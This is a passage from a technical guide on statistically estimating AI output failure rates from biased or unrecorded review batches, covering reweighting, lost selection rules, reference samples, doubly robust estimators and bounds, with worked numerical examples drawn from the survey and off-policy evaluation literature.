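Successive states of a simulated molecule resemble each other, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent draws. Shirts and Chodera warn that ignoring this can make the calculated uncertainty far too small, and they thin out the states from each simulation before combining the simulations. *Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis* (Li, Van Koten and colleagues, 2022) derives an error formula that allows for the resemblance and divides the total error among the simulations. In the paper's numerical tests, the time a simulation took to produce an effectively new state contributed considerably to the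 error. Outputs from one conversation or user can also resemble each other, so a developer should treat the whole conversation or user as the unit when calculating standard errors.

### Weighted training

Laforgue and Clémençon use Vardi's weights to train predictive models. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training examples. If those examples come from several biased samples, the model fits the pool better than the population. Laforgue and Clémençon instead solve Vardi's equations for the weights and minimise the weighted average error. Most machine-learning libraries accept a weight for each example, so the training program needs no changes. The selection rules may depend on the correct answer as well as the input, so the method can handle a batch that contains only confirmed failures.

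With high probability, the trained model's expected error exceeds that of the best model of its type by at most a constant times √(log n / n), where n is the size of the pool. A random sample of n examples gives a bound of the same order. The proof for the pool requires known rules, full coverage, a connected graph with a minimum overlap on each link, and batches that each make up a minimum share of the pool.

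However, the constant can be very large. One factor in it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of M/m, where M is the highest inclusion probability under any rule and m is the inclusion probability of the hardest output to catch, under the rule most likely to catch it. In the running example, M is 1 and m is 0.01, so this factor is at least 100 million. So although the theorem shows that the error eventually shrinks at the normal rate, it gives no useful limit on the error for a pool of 6,950 outputs.

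In one experiment, Laforgue and Clémençon used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained models on 9,900 middle-aged people plus 100 people from the whole population, then tested them on 5,000 others. The table gives prediction scores averaged over 100 runs, where higher is better.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
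| Pool without weights | 78.7 | 83.5 |
| Pool with Vardi's weights | 80.9 | 84.1 |
| The 100 unbiased examples only | 78.0 | 80.5 |

Using the weights worked slightly better than ignoring the bias or discarding the biased sample. When highly educated people were overrepresented instead, logistic regression scored 64.0 without weights, about 16 points lower than with them.

Laforgue and Clémençon's simulations gave more mixed results. They predicted the length of a random three-dimensional vector from its coordinates, using four learning methods and 12 combinations of biased samples. Vardi's weights lowered the error in 34 of the 48 comparisons with unweighted training, raised it in 13 and left it unchanged in one. Ten of the 13 increases came from support vector regression. In one of these cases, the error rose from 0.015 to 0.038, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the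 losses as small. Without weights, support vector regression was the most accurate of the four methods. It probably had little bias to remove, while the weights made it depend more heavily on fewer examples.

A developer training a new detector should compare weighted and unweighted versions on held-out outputs, and weight those outputs to represent the traffic the detector will scan. Laforgue and Clémençon's experiments used exact rules, because they had created the biased samples themselves. Clémençon and colleagues later extended the guarantee to approximate rules, provided that the errors in the rules shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the pool grows.

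## Batches whose selection rule was never recorded

For an *unrecorded batch*, the developer has the reviewed outputs and the experts' verdicts but never wrote down the selection rule. Any weights therefore rely on a guess about the rule, and collecting more data doesn't reduce the error from a wrong guess. In the running example, assuming version 2's rule for both batches would give a failure rate of 5.85% instead of 1.096%. Sometimes the developer can reconstruct the rule well enough to keep the batch. Otherwise, the developer can either report wide bounds or leave the batch out.

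### How a wrong rule biases the estimate

Let π̄(x) again be the true average inclusion probability of output x, and let π̂(x) be the one the developer assumes. Let Y(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. Experts review a share π̄(x) of outputs like x on average, and each reviewed one counts 1/π̂(x) times. Therefore

expected estimate = average over all outputs of Y(x) · π̄(x) / π̂(x).

Strehl et al. (2010) proved this in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* for online advertising logs where nobody had recorded how the system chose its ads. Their proof, like the one for the balance heuristic, requires that the population stay the same and that the rules not depend on the data being weighted.

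The next table applies the formula to a developer who has lost version 1's rule and uses version 2's for everything.

| Kind | True average probability | Assumed probability | Ratio | True failures per 100,000 | Estimated failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| B | 0.505 | 0.01 | 50.5 | 100 | 5,050 |
| C | 0.505 | 1 | 0.505 | 400 | 202 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 96 | 96 |
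| All | | | | 1,096 | 5,848 |

Nearly all of the error comes from kind B. Version 1 flagged 1,000 of these outputs, but the developer treats them as if a 1% audit had found them by chance, and so counts each one a hundred times. The usual confidence interval runs from about 4.8% to 6.9%. Ten times as much data would narrow it to between 5.5% and 6.2%, which is still far from the true rate.

*Inference for Nonprobability Samples* (Elliott and Valliant, 2017) describes the *Literary Digest* poll for the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine collected 2.3 million responses, mostly from its own subscribers and from owners of cars and telephones, and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state but two. Several pollsters with much smaller but more representative samples predicted the result correctly.

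Assuming too low a probability does more damage than assuming one that is too high, because it can let a few failures dominate the estimate, whereas too high a probability can at worst make some failures almost disappear from it. Strehl and colleagues therefore raise any assumed probability below a chosen floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.1, the wrong rule in the table would give 1.22% instead of 5.85%. That is close to the truth mainly because the errors offset each other. The estimate would still have five times too many failures of kind B and a tenth of the right number of kind D. With the correct rules, the same floor would lower the estimate from 1.096% to 1.01%.

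If every true probability is at least as high as the floor, the bias is provably at most the root-mean-square error of the assumed probabilities divided by the floor. This guarantee is hard to use with a 1% audit, because guaranteeing a bias below 0.1 percentage points would require a root-mean-square error below 0.00001.

Errors also multiply when a review depends on several steps. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that the bias from misjudging the probability of each decision in a sequence can grow exponentially with the sequence's length. Suppose an output has to pass a sampling step, a filter for false alarms and a researcher's choice before anyone labels it. If the developer underestimates each of the three probabilities by 20%, the output's weight will be 1/0.8³ times what it should be, or almost double.

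### A lost threshold

How much the developer can recover depends on what is missing. The balance heuristic doesn't need batch labels, because it gives an output the same weight whichever batch it came from, but own-batch weighting does. Agarwal and colleagues cite a method for this situation that estimates the probability that a particular version was in use.

If the detector is still available but its threshold was not recorded, the lowest score among the flagged outputs is a good estimate of the threshold. Suppose the threshold was 0.6 and version 1 flagged 2,000 outputs with scores spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. The lowest score would be about 0.6002 on average. With only 20 flagged outputs, it would be about 0.62.

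Estimating the threshold from the lowest score assumes that every output in the batch was included because it reached the threshold. A single output that a colleague added after a user complained could put the lowest score far below the threshold. If the log doesn't separate flagged outputs from audited ones, the lowest score doesn't indicate the threshold, and the developer should instead look for the score at which the number of reviewed outputs jumps. With a 1% audit, outputs just above the threshold are about a hundred times as likely to be in the batch as outputs just below it.

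The threshold may also have changed during the batch. If it was 0.8 for half of the scanned outputs and 0.6 for the rest, the developer would infer from the lowest score that version 1 had flagged everything above 0.6, and failures scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 would count half as much as they should. A histogram of the scores would show a step at 0.8, and if the outputs are dated, plotting scores against dates would show when the threshold changed.

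### Approximate rules in image collections

Clémençon and colleagues infer thresholds in a similar way, from the lowest and highest values in each dataset. They state that estimated thresholds are accurate enough for their guarantee on approximate rules. But that guarantee requires a limit on the error for every item, and strictly speaking an estimated hard threshold doesn't meet it. An output between the true threshold and the inferred one has a true probability of selection of 1 and an assumed probability of 0, however close the two thresholds are. Few outputs fall into so small a gap, so the practical effect is probably minor.

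They tested approximate rules on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two standard sets of 50,000 small training images each, with 10 and 100 classes. In one experiment, they divided the classes into five groups and built five datasets, each containing mostly one group and a smaller share of the next. They estimated each dataset's rule from its class counts, knowing that all classes were equally common in the test images. On CIFAR10, the trained model's accuracy rose from 90.0% when the smaller share was 0.1% to 91.0% when it was 20%, compared with 92.9% for a model trained on the original images. On CIFAR100, it rose from 62.0% to 65.0%, compared with 69.8%.

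The five datasets together had the same mix of classes as the original collection, so the correct weights were all equal and simply merging the datasets would have worked. The results therefore don't show that the weights helped. They show how much errors in the weights reduce accuracy, together with some loss from drawing images with replacement, which leaves some out.

The other experiment is closer to the case of a lost threshold. Clémençon and colleagues sorted images into eight datasets by the hue, saturation and brightness of their borders. Images outside a dataset's colour range could still enter it, with a probability that fell with distance from the range. The assumed rule instead gave a probability of 1 to every image between the dataset's lowest and highest values. In one version all the datasets were the same size, and in the other each was 25% smaller than the one before.

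| Overlap setting | CIFAR10, equal sizes | CIFAR10, unequal sizes | CIFAR100, equal sizes | CIFAR100, unequal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.9% | 32.5% | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 80.4% | 61.9% | 37.7% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 60.5% | 38.2% | 20.0% |

More overlap helped up to a point. But the results include no accuracy for the unweighted pool, so they don't show whether an approximate rule is better than none. The results are also hard to explain by selection alone. At the widest setting, every image had at least 70% of the maximum chance of entering each dataset, so the datasets were close to random samples. Even so, with datasets of equal size, the model was 13 points less accurate on CIFAR10 than one trained on the original images. Clémençon and colleagues acknowledge that developers must choose the form of the rule case by case and that there is no general way to predict how much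 reweighting will help.

### A lost detector

If the detector is gone, the developer can estimate its selection rule by comparing the batch with a *reference sample*, a random sample of outputs from the same population. The reference sample can be large because experts don't need to read it.

Put batch k and n_r reference outputs into one dataset and train a classifier to tell which of the two an output came from. On average, the batch contains N_k p(x) π_k(x) outputs like x, and the reference sample contains n_r p(x). If e(x) is the probability that an output like x came from the batch, then

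e(x) / (1 − e(x)) = N_k p(x) π_k(x) / (n_r p(x)) = N_k π_k(x) / n_r.

The density p(x) cancels again, which leaves

π_k(x) = (n_r / N_k) · e(x) / (1 − e(x)).

Without the scan total N_k, this gives the rule only up to a constant factor. But the balance heuristic uses the product N_k π_k(x), which equals n_r times the classifier's odds, so with a reference sample we don't have to recover the constants from overlapping batches. For example, batch 1 contains 20 outputs of kind C, and a reference sample of 10,000 would contain about 200. The odds are 20/200 = 0.1, so N_1 π_1(x) is 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000, which matches 100,000 × 0.01.

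Elliott and Valliant derive weights of this form for surveys of volunteers, using a separate random survey as the reference sample. Their derivation assumes that both samples are small shares of the population, so that hardly anyone is in both. That would be a poor assumption for kind A, since experts review all of it. Beresovsky, Gershunskaya and Savitsky (2023), in *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples*, prove that the formula is exact however much the samples overlap, as long as an item in both appears twice in the combined dataset. A developer who draws the reference sample from the outputs that version 1 scanned should therefore leave the duplicates in.

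The same approach works even if every rule is lost. Strehl and colleagues point out that a system that always makes one choice on Monday and another on Tuesday can be treated as choosing between them at random, provided that both days bring the same kind of cases. The developer can likewise compare the whole pool with the reference sample and estimate the average rule directly. In the running example, this amounts to taking each kind's failure rate from the pool and its frequency from the reference sample:

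50% × 1% + 10% × 1% + 20% × 2% + 0.1% × 96% = 1.096%.

The standard error would be about 8.5% of the true rate with 10,000 reference outputs and about 6.9% with 100,000, which is almost as low as it would be if the selection rules were known.

Those figures assume that the classifier picks up every difference that matters. It doesn't need to separate kinds B and C, because their average inclusion probability is the same. But if it can't separate kind B from kind D, perhaps because version 1 was triggered by something missing from the classifier's inputs, the estimated failure rate would be 4.3%. Together, B and D make up 97% of the reference sample and 2,930 outputs in the pool, about 103 of which are failures.

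According to Beresovsky and colleagues, the method assumes that every item has some chance of entering the batch, that selection does not depend on the outcome once the classifier's inputs are taken into account, and that items enter the samples independently. Elliott and Valliant write that in most applications nobody can verify the assumption about outcomes. They cite a review of 19 comparisons between online volunteer surveys and interviews with random samples. Only one comparison found consistently equivalent results, and weighting generally did little to reduce the differences. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) calls for careful checks of how well the available variables explain both who took part and what they answered.

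Developers have one advantage over pollsters, because the detector selected outputs using only the output itself and perhaps some associated data. If the developer still has all of this data, a good enough classifier could in principle learn the detector's rule. The classifier's probabilities must be accurate, though, and ranking outputs well is not enough. The reference sample must also come from the same period as the batch, or the classifier will learn changes in traffic as if they were part of the detector's rule.

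The method requires much more expert review if the developer kept only confirmed failures. Elliott and Valliant give a version of the formula for this case, with injuries as their example, but it compares the batch with a reference sample of failures. Experts would have to read 10,000 randomly chosen outputs to find about 110 failures. Those reviews alone would be enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of about 9.5%, so the old batch would no longer be needed for that purpose.

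### When an estimated rule beats the true one

An estimated rule can give a more precise answer than the true one. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) used the recorded choices of one software agent to predict how well another would do. Replacing the first agent's true probabilities of choosing each action with the frequencies in the same data often reduced the mean squared error, and it worked better than estimating the probabilities from separate data.

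Weights based on the observed selection frequencies correct for chance variation in how many outputs are selected. Suppose version 1's audit selects each of the 98,000 unflagged outputs with a probability of 1% and happens to select 1,020 instead of the expected 980. Weighting each selected output by 98,000 / 1,020, or about 96, corrects for the surplus, whereas a weight of 100 does not.

Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, show that in a simple case, using estimated selection probabilities has exactly the same effect as adding predictions of the outcome and correcting them with the data. Kallus and colleagues' estimator has the same form and barely improves precision when failures are rare, so a developer who has the true selection rule gains almost nothing by estimating it.

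Estimation also has drawbacks. Zhou and colleagues find that letting the estimated probabilities depend on more information lowers the variance in large samples but raises the bias in small ones. Hanna and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the right answer if the model can represent the true rule, but warn that a very flexible model can overfit. Their data also include every situation the agent faced, regardless of what it did, but a developer whose batch has no recorded selection rule usually lacks the outputs that experts did not review and has to use the reference sample in their place.

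### Predictions as a safeguard

Predictions help more when the rule may be wrong. If q(x) is the predicted chance of failure and m(x) the true one, the estimator with predictions has the error

average over all outputs of (q(x) − m(x)) · (1 − π̄(x) / π̂(x)).

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) derives this product. The error is zero if either the predictions or the assumed probabilities are right, and small if one of them is nearly right. In the running example, applying version 2's rule to both batches without predictions gives an estimate of 5.85%, which is 4.75 percentage points too high. If every prediction were 20% too low, the error would be a fifth of that and the estimate would be 2.05%. If every prediction were 20% too high, the estimate would be 0.15%.

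The developer can train the prediction model on the pool without knowing the selection rules. Selection doesn't depend on the verdict, so the failure rate within each kind is right on average. The predictions for kind D would be poor, because the model would have only about two failures of that kind to learn from. That does no harm here, because the assumed probability for kind D happens to be correct.

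*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) tests this safeguard. The task was to produce ranges that contain the true outcome a set share of the time, using data from a system that favoured some actions over others. When the researchers replaced the true selection probabilities with equal ones, the method that relied on weights alone did no better than a method that ignored selection. The version that also used predictions missed its target by only about three percentage points.

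### Undocumented choices by people

Selection by a detector that has since been lost is easier to deal with than a person's choice of which flagged outputs to read. A person who picks the worst-looking outputs has already partly judged them, whereas the detector selected outputs without access to the experts' verdicts.

Suppose version 1 flags its usual 2,000 outputs, 600 of them failures, but the experts have time to read only 1,000. They choose the ones that look worst, which include 480 of the failures (80%) and 37% of the harmless outputs. If the log records only that they read half of the flagged outputs, the developer will double 480 and report 960 failures instead of 600.

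Write r_1 for the chance that experts read a flagged failure and r_0 for the chance that they read a flagged harmless output. Then

odds of failure among reviewed outputs = odds of failure among flagged outputs × r_1 / r_0.

The reviewed outputs give only the left side. A high value could mean that failures are common or that the experts were good at picking them, and more reviews chosen in the same way can't show which. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) tries to separate the two with a logistic model in which the chance of selection depends on the outcome, and a second model for the outcomes in the sample. The method also needs a reference sample, and it can fail to identify a single answer. Any answer it does identify depends on the assumed form of the two models, which a developer would have little reason to trust when nobody documented how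 the outputs were chosen.

If the developer kept the flagged outputs that nobody picked, a much simpler solution is to have experts read a random 100 of the 1,000 unread outputs. They would find 12 failures on average. Counting each of these ten times gives 480 + 120 = 600 failures, with a standard error of about 5%.

### Bounds from a range of weights

When the unread outputs are also gone, the developer may still be able to say how unequal the weights could be. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, calculate the lowest and highest possible average when each selection probability lies within a stated range. They applied the method to needles collected by a syringe tracking and testing programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

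For failures the calculation is short. Suppose experts reviewed 100 outputs and found 30 failures, and no output should count more than five times as much as any other. The failure share is highest if every failure has a weight of 5 and every harmless output a weight of 1:

(30 × 5) / (30 × 5 + 70) = 68.2%.

It is lowest if the weights are the other way round:

30 / (30 + 70 × 5) = 7.9%.

The bounds don't include sampling error, which would widen the range. They can also miss the true failure rate if the chosen factor is too small. In the example of experts who picked the worst-looking outputs, 48% of the reviewed outputs were failures and r_1 was 2.15 times r_0. A developer who allowed for a factor of 2 would get a range from 31.6% to 64.9%, which just misses the true rate of 30%.

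For a batch that mixes flagged and audited outputs, the credible range of weights is usually too wide to be useful. If the developer knows only that the weights in batch 1 lie between 1 and 100, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.25% to 96%. Knowing that version 1 scanned 100,000 outputs narrows this range to 0.6% to 60%, because the weights must then add up to 100,000.

Other known totals can narrow the bounds in the same way. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) develops this idea for large health studies whose volunteers differ from the population, and applies it to the effect of education on income in UK Biobank. Suppose that 50 of the 100 reviewed outputs came from coding agents and 25 of those were failures, as were five of the other 50. If coding agents produced exactly half of all flagged outputs according to the traffic log,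 their outputs must also carry half of the total weight. With a factor of 5, the range shrinks from 7.9–68.2% to 10–50%.

*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (2017) tightens the bounds of Aronow and Lee by assuming that the distribution of outcomes is symmetric or has another regular shape. That can help with a quantity such as income, but a verdict is either 0 or 1, so its distribution is fully determined by the failure rate and has no other shape to use.

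### Whether to keep the batch

Leaving out an unrecorded batch costs precision, while keeping it risks bias. In the running example, the standard error is 6.8% of the true rate with both batches and 13.1% with batch 2 alone. Squared bias and squared standard error add up to the mean squared error, so keeping batch 1 pays only if

bias² + 6.8² < 13.1²,

which means a bias of less than about 11% of the true rate. If the developer reconstructed version 1's rule and made every inclusion probability 25% too low, the pooled estimate would be about 11% too high. Using version 2's rule for both batches makes the estimate more than five times too high, so dropping batch 1 is far better than that.

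The limit is lower when the remaining data are better. If batch 2 were the unrecorded one, the developer would have only batch 1, with a standard error of about 20%, and could accept a bias of up to 19%. If batch 2 had a known rule and were ten times as large, its standard error would be 4.1%, and batch 1 would be worth keeping only if the bias stayed below about 3%. An old unrecorded batch therefore becomes less useful as the developer collects more well-documented data.

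The developer can't measure a bias of 11% by comparing the failure rates from the two batches, because even with correct weights the difference between them has a standard error of about 24% of the true rate. The decision has to depend on how much the developer knows about the old rule. An inferred threshold for a surviving detector will often be accurate enough. A rule that a classifier reconstructed might also be accurate enough, if it passes the checks described below. I would not count on that accuracy for a batch that people selected by eye.

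Part of the batch may be safe to keep. If 1,000 of the reviews in batch 1 had been a random sample of all outputs, their inclusion probability would be 1% regardless of which outputs version 1 flagged. Adding only those reviews to batch 2 would lower the standard error from 13.1% to 9.4%. OpenAI's moderation team had such a sample in its random pipeline. An audit of unflagged outputs is less robust because its selection rule depends on which outputs the lost detector flagged.

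Laforgue and Clémençon state that no learning method can offer statistical guarantees without some understanding of how the selection worked. Even without such guarantees, a batch whose selection rule was never recorded can still be useful for training the next detector, because the developer will test that detector on other data anyway.

### Checks against full logs

The harmless outputs are more informative than the failures for checking an assumed rule because there are many more of them. The developer can use them to estimate quantities such as the number of outputs scanned or the share in each language, then compare the estimates with the true values from complete logs.

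*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) describes two such tests for recorded selection probabilities. The first compares how often the system made a choice with how often the probabilities imply it should have. If version 2's rule had applied to batch 1, experts would have reviewed about 3,970 outputs, but the batch contains 2,980. This test requires scores for all the scanned outputs, or for a random sample of them. The second test is similar to adding up the weights and uses the inverse probabilities of the selected items. Under version 2's rule, the weights in batch 2 add up correctly, but those in batch 1 add up to 197,020 instead of 100,000, which shows that the rule is wrong for batch 1.

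The paper calls this verification one of the most critical steps in this kind of evaluation and warns that small errors matter most when probabilities are near zero. For example, if a 1% audit ran at 0.8%, the estimate would miss a fifth of kind D. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) extends such tests to advertising logs where the available choices vary between page views. Its tests are valid only if every possible choice had some chance of selection, so a developer without an audit can apply them only to outputs within the coverage.

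A more detailed check compares the weighted pool with the log group by group. The scan log for batch 2 shows that version 2 flags 3% of outputs. Under the wrong rule, the weighted pool implies 2%, because it undercounts kind C. The developer can also compare the pool and the log by language, length, product or time of day. The developer should keep some of these features out of the classifier that reconstructs the rule, because the weights may match the features used to fit them even when the rule is otherwise wrong.

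None of these checks would detect that the experts picked the worst-looking half of the flagged outputs, unless their choices followed one of the logged features. The experts read 1,000 outputs, each with an assumed weight of 2, so the weights add up to the 2,000 outputs that version 1 flagged. The estimate for that group is still 60% too high, because the log doesn't record how many of the unread outputs were failures.
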